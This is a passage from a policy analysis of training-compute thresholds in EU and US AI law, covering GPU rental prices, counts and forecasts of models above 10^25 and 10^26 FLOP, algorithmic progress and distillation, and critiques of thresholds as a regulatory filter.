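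Data can be another constraint. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came just short of 10^25 FLOP in pre-training with 33 trillion tokens. To reach 10^26 FLOP with a model of that size, a developer would need about 340 trillion tokens. With the same data, the developer would need a model that uses about 500 billion parameters per token, ten times as many as V4-Pro. Larger models are harder to train because no single chip can hold them. Patel and Nishball estimate that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters can take up 10.8 terabytes during training, which would fill the memory of 135 H100s before the run had processed any data.

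Funding might also be harder to raise. MacCarthy expects the crash to lower share prices and economic activity as well as data-centre prices. Investors who had just lost money on AI would be less willing to pay for another large training run, even if chips were cheap. In 2024, funding for new model developers shrank as H100 rents fell. Developers that already have a skilled team and some cash are therefore more likely to benefit from a glut than complete newcomers.

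### The case that no glut is near

The rise in rents during 2026 is the clearest evidence against an early glut. In 2025, financial analysts were criticising cloud companies for assuming a GPU would stay useful for six years. By early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rents they had agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases until 2028. On 28 November 2026, EconoTimes reported that H100 and H200 rents had risen over the week, even though the newer B300 was getting cheaper.

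Forecasts also show demand exceeding supply. Morgan Stanley, cited by MacCarthy, forecasts demand for about 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, against 51 gigawatts of new facilities, and 86 against 68 in 2028. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects demand to exceed supply through 2029. Local opposition is also slowing construction. MacCarthy notes that Texas and New York have halted new AI data centres and that, by one count, $260 billion of projects have been cancelled in 2026.

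MacCarthy accepts that there is a shortage but argues that it is temporary. The four largest builders alone are expected to spend roughly $750 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over the next decade. These plans depend on revenue that AI companies have yet to earn. On Morgan Stanley's figures, the shortage would disappear if demand were 9% below forecast in 2027, or 21% below in 2028. Demand would have to fall much further below forecast to create a glut that brought H100s down to $0.50.

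Lenders have already become more cautious. Global AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). This could be an early sign of the collapse in investment that MacCarthy expects. But less borrowing means fewer new data centres, which would keep chips scarce if customers kept paying for AI. Chip rents would fall sharply only if demand dropped faster than construction slowed, and builders have already ordered many of the chips that will arrive in 2027.

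## How many models and developers are above the thresholds?

Epoch AI's public estimates put 36 models from 13 developers above 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. Two of them, or three on an older estimate, are also above 10^26, the threshold in the US state laws. The true numbers are almost certainly higher, because Epoch AI has no estimate for most leading models released since mid-2025.

### The documented count

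Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Its later table of capability scores, which covers releases up to June 2026, includes three others above that threshold: OpenAI's GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25), xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25).

| Country | Developers, with number of models | Models above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (9), Google (6), Anthropic (5), xAI (3), Meta (2), Inflection (2), Nvidia (1) | 28 |
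| China | Z.ai (2), Alibaba (1), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 5 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

The models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, and possibly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The older list has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but the later table leaves its compute blank.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26 in April 2025. The documented count above 10^25 has therefore grown by only about six in 20 months, after jumping from 4 to 24 during 2024.

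Most of that slowdown is probably due to companies not disclosing their training compute. Epoch AI's capability table has no compute figure for at least 17 main releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta between August 2025 and June 2026, not counting smaller, faster or "Pro" versions. These releases include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. All five companies had already passed 10^25 with earlier, weaker models.

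The size of the largest known run also suggests that information is missing. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run should have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but the largest known run was still Grok 4's, from July 2025.

The estimates are rough. If a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would match the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

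Epoch AI labels its figures for all three later additions "speculative", meaning it expects them to be accurate only within a factor of 30. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI can't confidently rule out that they exceed it.

### Why some reports said 12 and others more than 30

In April 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reported 12 models above 10^25, a count it attributed to Epoch AI. In May, the same website's *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* reported more than 30, again citing Epoch AI. Another article on the site treated the difference as real growth, with more than 18 models crossing the threshold in about 12 days.

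The figure of 12 models can't be right, since Epoch AI had already counted about 30 a year earlier. It is probably the number of developers. Epoch AI's 33 listed models come from 12 developers, and Longterm Wiki also gives 12 as the number of organisations that have trained a model above 10^25.

The counts may also differ because of how users filter the database. DataHub's copy of Epoch AI's data has one field for models estimated to be over 10^25 and another for models that may be, so the count depends on which field a user selects.

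### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They start from all the compute available for AI and divide it among models in five steps:

1. **Project the total.** They assume that compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two rates: 3.4-fold, from a forecast made for the "AI 2027" scenario, and 6.3-fold, the growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023. The first gets three times as much weight.
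2. **Take the share for released models.** They assign 40% of the total to training models that developers release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.
3. **Set the size of the largest run.** It takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute for released models.
4. **Divide the compute by model size.** From 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of the training compute. Models between 10 and 100 times smaller than the largest took about 9%, and so on. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues, with small variations.
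5. **Draw models and count them.** A program picks models at random in each size range until it has used up the compute for that range, then counts those above each threshold. It repeats the whole simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

The third step has a large effect on the count. If the largest run uses 5% of the year's training compute, there is enough compute for about 56 models of average size within a factor of ten of that run. If it uses 50%, there is enough for only about five.

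The table shows the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets, next to the number of models that Epoch AI has documented.

| End of year | Forecast above 10^25 | Documented | Forecast above 10^26 | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 36 | 7 (3–11) | 2 or 3 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | At least 36 | 24 (12–38) | At least 2 or 3 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | – | 47 (27–81) | – |
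| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | – | 81 (45–148) | – |

The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises every year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028 on the median forecast. If the threshold were instead set relative to the largest training run, the number of new models above it each year would stay roughly constant.

### How reliable the forecast is

Kumar and Manning's data come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, researchers cite it widely or it cost more than $1 million to train. Less prominent models are missing, so the medians are likely to be too low. The bias should grow as frontier models move further above the 10^25 threshold and a larger number of obscure models pass it. When Kumar and Manning assumed that smaller models get a much larger share of the compute than the database shows, their median for 2028 rose from 165 to 359 models.

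The inputs are also based on only a few years of data, and the weights in the first step are subjective. Weighting the two growth rates equally gives a median of 195 for 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the 90% intervals contained every observed count. This is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data from the same years, though they call it considerable evidence for the forecast. The close match for 2024 is stronger evidence, although they had set that year's largest run to its actual size.

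The years since then are a fairer test. For the end of 2025, the documented count of 36 models above 10^25 is within the forecast interval but below the median. Including all 22 of Epoch AI's borderline models would raise the count to 58, still within the interval. Above 10^26, the documented count is at or just below the bottom of the interval.

For 2026, the documented count is far below the forecast for both thresholds, but this is weak evidence against the forecast because so many models have no compute estimate. If each of the 17 main releases without an estimate came from a separate run of more than 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 53, just inside the forecast interval. Several of them probably share a base model, which Epoch AI would count only once, but the 17 also exclude everything released after June. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026)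 reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with the forecast.

There is more reason to doubt the forecast for 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that GPT-5, released six months later, took about the same. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-4.5 was widely seen as disappointing, and reports that companies were no longer getting enough benefit from larger pre-training runs. If other developers also held back from larger training runs, fewer models than forecast would have passed 10^26.

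But developers could easily have afforded a training run of 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, dozens of times the cost of such a run at October's rental price for H100s.

### Epoch AI's scenarios

A month after Kumar and Manning, Epoch AI published *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), with its own projections and an interactive tool. The paper starts from the largest training run in a given year instead of the total supply of compute. It calculates that run's size from the money invested in the cluster, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release that year and distributes them across smaller sizes according to the historical pattern.

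Epoch AI gives three scenarios, which differ in investment, the total number of models, and the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Above 10^26 by 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
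| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints and companies finish the clusters they are already building but don't build larger ones. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. Epoch AI halved the size of the largest cluster in that scenario, from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion, because training all the projected models would otherwise have needed more electricity than even high forecasts allowed for.

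For the start of 2027, Epoch AI's median forecast of about 30 models is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. The gap widens by 2028, with Epoch AI projecting about 80 models and Kumar and Manning 47. Part of the difference probably comes from Kumar and Manning's assumption that training gets a smaller share of compute from 2027. The forecasts' closeness for 2027 only modestly supports either one, because both extrapolate from the same database.

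Epoch AI tested its approach by using data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. Across four thresholds, the predictions were off by five models on average. That error is fairly small for a low threshold but large for one that only a few models have passed. The median scenario projected about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, but two or three were documented by then.

### How much of the growth comes from cheap compute?

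More models pass a fixed threshold when developers have larger budgets, when operations get cheaper, or when each developer releases more models. So far, growing budgets have mattered far more than falling prices.

Anthropic's compute spending ran at an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. By contrast, the number of operations a dollar buys on a rented H100 rose by about 12% from early 2023 to October 2026. For a company that owns its chips, the trend in hardware price-performance is a better guide, and it implies that operations per dollar rose by a factor of about 3.7 over the same period.

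Growth in compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in the number of operations each dollar buys, so the two contributions can be compared on a logarithmic scale. Cheaper operations would account for about 2% of the growth in Anthropic's compute based on H100 rental prices, and about 22% based on the hardware trend. These figures are rough because the spending also covers running models for customers. Falling prices may also have encouraged some of the extra spending.

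The trends behind Epoch AI's median scenario give a similar result. Investment in the largest run grows about threefold a year, hardware price-performance 1.3-fold, and the length of the run 1.13-fold. Hardware therefore contributes about 18% of the growth in training compute. In Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, changing the hardware assumption affected the number of models above 10^26 much less than changing the investment assumption did.

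By mid-2025, when Epoch AI's list of 33 models ends, one-year H100 contracts cost 36% less than in early 2023. If the price had not fallen and every developer had spent the same number of dollars, each training run would have been up to 36% smaller. Six of the 25 listed models with a numerical estimate would then have fallen below the 10^25 threshold: Aramco's Metabrain, Z.ai's GLM-4, Mistral Large, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and both Inflection models.

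Even six is probably too many, because Inflection-2 came out in 2023, before most of the decline, and Huawei makes its own AI chips. The other 19 models would have passed the threshold anyway.

The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models.

Cheap compute could matter much more in future, because many models are now just below the EU threshold. Epoch AI's capability table includes at least nine with estimates between 4 × 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, most of them Chinese. If H100 rents fell to $1 an hour, compute would be 64% cheaper. All nine models would then pass 10^25 FLOP if their developers spent the same amount on similar runs. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, would join the 13 developers already above the threshold.

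The number of models above a fixed compute level can grow quickly once the frontier is far past it, as happened with the older benchmark of 10^23 FLOP. Two models were above it in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024). By May 2025 there were at least 324. Epoch AI attributes the growth to higher investment and cheaper hardware. At October 2026 rental prices, 10^23 FLOP costs about $95,000, so the price no longer keeps many companies out.

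### From models to regulated companies

Far fewer companies than models are subject to the EU's systemic-risk rules. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. In July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered. In the same statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. The 13 documented developers are still within the range the drafters assumed, but regulators have more work with their 36 models than they would if each developer had only one.

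Some of those models may have no EU duties. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act doesn't apply to models offered only outside the EU, such as those available only in China. They were also unsure whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 count as general-purpose models. Another of the 36, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI listed it. 张颖 (2026) explains in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

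Other companies could come under the rules by modifying an existing large model instead of training one from scratch. Under EU guidelines that Epoch AI cites, a modified model counts as a distinct model if modifying it took more than a third of the original training compute. For a base model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $3 million of compute at October's H100 rental prices. Epoch AI's count leaves out most such variants.

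The EU's first enforcement steps don't show how many companies are above its systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. 张颖 reports that they went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies, but the Commission has not published the full list. A model can count as general-purpose with far less compute than the threshold, so many recipients may be well below it.

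In the United States, the developers documented as above 10^26 are xAI and perhaps Anthropic. OpenAI and Google could well be above it too, since one run of that size would take only a small part of their budgets. Some state duties also depend on a developer's revenue, so passing 10^26 doesn't always subject a developer to every duty.

Regulators should have a better count than the public because providers must notify the European Commission when a model meets the EU threshold, even if they don't publish its training compute. Article 52 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list would identify the regulated models but need not disclose each one's training compute.

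## How can one threshold catch too much and too little at once?

A threshold is over-inclusive when it covers models that lawmakers did not mean to regulate, and under-inclusive when it misses models that they did. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations can become both at once. As the largest training runs grow, models trained with 10^25 FLOP fall further behind the frontier but stay covered. Better training methods also let developers match the models lawmakers had in mind with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold misses these newer models.

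Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models, but also more of the capable ones that took little compute to train. Lowering it would catch more capable models, along with many harmless ones.

### Three rates of change

How quickly this happens depends on three rates:

- **Growth of the largest training runs.** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.
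- **Change in the price of an operation.** On Epoch AI's hardware trend, a dollar spent on new AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, but H100 rents have not followed.
- **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods and data reduce the compute that a given capability needs. Estimates vary widely. The example below uses threefold a year, with tenfold for comparison.

Suppose the most capable model in the world takes 10^25 FLOP to train and that this costs $10 million, roughly the price in early 2023.

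| Years later | Largest run, in FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP on the hardware trend | FLOP to match the original model, at threefold progress | The same, at tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | $10 million | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | $6.7 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | $4.5 million | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | $3.0 million | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |
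| 4 | 6.3 × 10^27 | $2.0 million | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^21 |

After four years, the largest run uses 625 times the threshold, and a startup can reach 10^25 FLOP for $2 million. But if algorithmic progress cuts the compute a model needs to a third each year, a developer can match the original model with about 1% of the threshold. That run would cost about $120,000 if rents stayed flat, or $25,000 if they followed the hardware trend.

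The threshold would have to rise to 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP to keep its place relative to the frontier, but fall to 1.2 × 10^23, about 50,000 times lower, to cover every model as capable as the original. Price matters much less. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to about 5 × 10^25 to keep the cost of reaching it at $10 million, or leave it unchanged if the price of renting compute stayed flat.

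Models trained with 10^25 FLOP also become common, as Kumar and Manning forecast. But after four years of better methods, a new model at 10^25 FLOP would be about as capable as one that needed 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute. Scharre projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, frontier models could have 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute and a million times its effective compute.

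Whether the threshold catches too much therefore depends on what lawmakers are worried about. If they want to watch for new, untested capabilities, a model far behind the frontier needs little attention. If they worry about a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the rule should still cover new models at 10^25 FLOP, and its main problem is the models it misses.

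### How fast is algorithmic progress?

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers need each model's training compute, its release date and a measure of capability that stays useful for years. Developers often keep the compute secret, and models soon reach top scores on most benchmarks, which then can no longer measure improvement.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analyzed 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

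*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates progress from the price of running a model instead. It uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because competition between the companies that run them should keep prices close to costs. Dividing the fall in those prices by the fall in hardware prices gives the improvement due to better methods, about threefold a year. This figure measures progress in running models, so it supports the training estimate only indirectly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both figures with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

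Newer estimates are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, including progress in post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates about sixtyfold. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far and averages the results using subjective weights.

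Sixtyfold progress a year surely can't last long. After four years at that rate, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model by running a single H100 for about 16 minutes. Epoch AI finds even its own figure of tenfold a year hard to explain, because it would imply a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are not that different in design.

Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain comes from better data, including data that stronger models generate. If so, a small developer's savings may depend on another company having already trained a large model.

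Some methods also save more compute in larger runs. One example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern continues at larger scales, developers well below a threshold will benefit less than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU threshold.

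Threefold a year is a fairly cautious assumption. Even at twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, a developer could after four years match the original model in the example with 6% of the threshold compute.

### Followers catch up while leaders move on

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine prices and methods into one quantity, compute efficiency. It describes how much performance a developer gets for its spending on training compute. Hardware price-performance turns dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into performance:

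performance = algorithmic efficiency (hardware price-performance (dollars))

Both have improved quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Pilz and colleagues describe two results of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new capabilities. A large company might be the first to train a model that can do some new task. Smaller companies and eventually individuals follow, but by then the large company's models can do much more.

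The example above gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a leading developer reaches a capability with a $10 million run. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and rents stayed flat, a company with $1 million could match it about 2.1 years later, and a group with $100,000 after 4.2 years. If rents also fell in line with the hardware trend, the delays would be 1.5 and 3.1 years. With tenfold yearly progress and flat rents, they would be one and two years.

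The performance effect supports raising the threshold. Dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the leaders' models, so a regulator with few staff should concentrate on those. The access effect supports lowering the threshold to the extent that better methods let followers reach the same capability with fewer operations. To the extent that the effect comes from cheaper operations, it supports raising the threshold, because more small developers can afford to cross a fixed one.

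Heim and Koessler make the same distinction. Cheaper chips don't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do, so they don't make it more dangerous. Raising the threshold in response would spare small developers, but society would have to accept more risk. Better methods also create a dilemma, because a threshold lowered to match them would cover many startups and academics. The AI Act directs the Commission to consider "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold, but doesn't state that the two can justify changes in opposite directions.

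Heim and Koessler also think a threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve. It can fall more slowly, or even rise, if society gets better at defending itself, because a given capability then becomes less dangerous. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading AI developers could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models do. They expect this to be much harder in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage.

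The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a ceiling. Once a model does a task about as well as anyone needs, more compute adds little, and followers catch up. For a harmful task with a low ceiling, a model far below the threshold could be as dangerous as one far above it.

### The projection of a $1 million frontier model

*Certified Safe* (2024) applies this dilemma to a proposed US regulator that would approve large models before their training and release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The paper discusses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, above which models would need approval. The regulator would want to raise the threshold to limit its workload, but also to lower it to keep covering dangerous models.

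The paper projects that a model with the capabilities implied by 10^26 FLOP, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost only $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. It credits these figures to Scharre. Its footnotes also give separate rates for hardware and algorithms: chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years, and the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Over four years, these rates give:

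| What improves | Cost falls by a factor of | Cost of matching the 2024 model | Operations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 4 | $37.5 million | 10^26 |
| Algorithms only | 64 | $2.3 million | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Both | 256 | $0.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The combined result is close to the paper's $1 million. Algorithms account for three quarters of the decline on a logarithmic scale, so the cost would fall to a few million dollars even if compute never got cheaper. This matters because the hardware part of the projection has so far not held for developers who rent H100s. In October 2026 they still paid about $95 million for 10^26 FLOP.

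The law would require approval for the model that costs $37.5 million to train, because the developer still uses 10^26 FLOP even though chips are cheaper, but not for the $0.6 million model, which takes only 1.6% of the threshold to train.

*Certified Safe* blurs this difference when it warns that, without a higher threshold, the regulator would oversee "any actor with even a few chips at its disposal". Eight H100s would need about 500 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Unless the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress, developers this small would fall outside the rule, however capable their models were.

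### Capable models below 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 is a clear case, since it scored about as well as GPT-4o but used only a third of the training compute set by the EU threshold. The original GPT-4, a weaker model released 21 months before V3, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times as much. The gap implies algorithmic progress of at least 2.9-fold a year. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed very little extra compute to perform about as well as OpenAI's o1.

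Much smaller runs have also produced useful models. Epoch AI reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on its parameter and token counts, GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the EU threshold. Epoch AI uses GPT models' MMLU scores to estimate progress of twofold to fivefold a year.

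By mid-2026, at least nine models had estimated training compute just below 10^25 FLOP. But the best models still come from developers that passed the threshold long ago. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. So the evidence that the threshold catches too little comes mainly from models that match the frontier of a year or more earlier. R1 is an exception because it nearly caught up with the leading models of its time.

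Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an example of distillation. This early "student" model kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger "teacher" and took 3% as much compute to train. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so the same reduction may not be possible for a general-purpose model. If it were, the student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training from the student's compute total. They include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but this adds little. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting 13 million exchanges. If each had 2,000 tokens and the teacher used 100 billion parameters per token, generating them all would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.05% of the EU threshold.

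Distillation matters most when the teacher and student belong to different companies. A company that distils its own large model is already covered by the rules because of the teacher, but a competitor that trains on the teacher's outputs may never pass a threshold.

Reasoning models perform extra operations each time they answer a question. A developer can also have a model produce many answers and choose the best. Training compute includes none of these operations.

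Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements after pre-training, including better prompting and tool use, can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25. Those estimates came before the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that on some benchmarks, reasoning was as big an improvement as the Transformer.

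In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Its later estimates put the two about equal. In either case, OpenAI released a better model without using more training compute.

Heim and Koessler expected improvements like these to matter less for thresholds, because they also help larger models, sometimes more than small ones. They doubted that such improvements would let a small model skip several generations, and suggested that regulators could allow for future gains by setting the threshold about ten times lower. Their argument holds when every developer uses the same methods at the same time, but it doesn't cover a small reasoning model that outperforms the large models of two years earlier, which is the case a fixed threshold has to deal with.

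*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that as gains come from sources other than larger pre-training runs, AI development will become more diffuse and harder to regulate. A compute glut would add to the problem because cheap chips would let users run a small model for longer on each question, and that extra compute would not count toward any threshold.

Training compute is a poor guide to narrow abilities. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reports that UniLSeg, a model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in images, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4. These cases are weaker evidence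 against the thresholds in current law, which cover general-purpose models. Lowering those thresholds enough to catch something like AlphaFold would make them useless as a filter.

### Hooker's criticism

Before most of this evidence existed, Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds would fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number. She predicted false negatives, meaning dangerous models that escape scrutiny because they are below the threshold. At the time she led the research arm of Cohere, a company that trains language models and therefore has an interest in how governments regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents a version of her case to policymakers.

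Hooker's main evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. In two years, the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77%. Some small models also beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

Parameter counts exaggerate that gap. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Gupta and colleagues list an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so the larger model used about five times as much compute, not 22 times. It still performed worse, so the example supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

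She also doubts that anyone can choose the right number. Regulators need to know when a particular ability will appear, but scaling laws predict this much less reliably than they predict a model's loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. An operation count also doesn't reflect safety training, so two models can have the same training compute even if only one developer has taught its model to refuse dangerous requests. And none of the AI laws she examined explained why its threshold was 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number.

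Hooker's complaint that the thresholds covered almost no existing models is out of date, because dozens are now above 10^25 FLOP. Her prediction of false negatives has held up better, as DeepSeek's models show.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This is compatible with much of Hooker's evidence. Among leading developers at a given date, the model trained with more compute is usually better, but her leaderboard compares models from different years, and methods changed over that time. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to find this year's frontier models, but a poor way to find every model as capable as those at the frontier three years ago.

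### Does a first filter solve the problem?

Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that a threshold is only an initial filter, to be followed by evaluations. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny, not a full measure of risk.

This deals with over-inclusion fairly well. If a filter selects a harmless model, an evaluation can show that it is harmless, and the regulator can lift the remaining duties. The developer then has to do only some extra testing and paperwork. The EU's rebuttable presumption allows duties to be lifted in this way, but the US state laws don't.

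The reply doesn't work for under-inclusion. Evaluation is required only above the threshold, so a model below it never gets the test that would reveal the danger, no matter how good the test is.

A regulator could set the threshold low enough to miss very little, but it would then have far more models to check. In the four-year example, the threshold would have to fall to about 10^23 FLOP. At least 324 models were above that level by May 2025, compared with about 30 above 10^25. Few of the models above 10^23 would have been dangerous, and their developers included many small organisations.

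Pilz and colleagues offer a better defence of the filter when they argue that new dangers appear first in the largest models. If so, a high threshold can serve as an early warning. Governments that test frontier models learn which capabilities are dangerous perhaps one to four years, at the rates above, before much smaller developers can reproduce them. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that time for measures that don't depend on finding every model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The time is much shorter if a leading developer publishes its model's parameters, because others then don't need to train anything.

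In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls training compute a workable proxy for the frontier but wants definitions to consider capability too. Requiring models to meet other conditions as well as the compute threshold, as South Korea does, can exclude harmless models but can't cover a dangerous one below the threshold. To cover that model, a law needs a separate criterion that applies regardless of training compute.

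### The EU's power to designate smaller models

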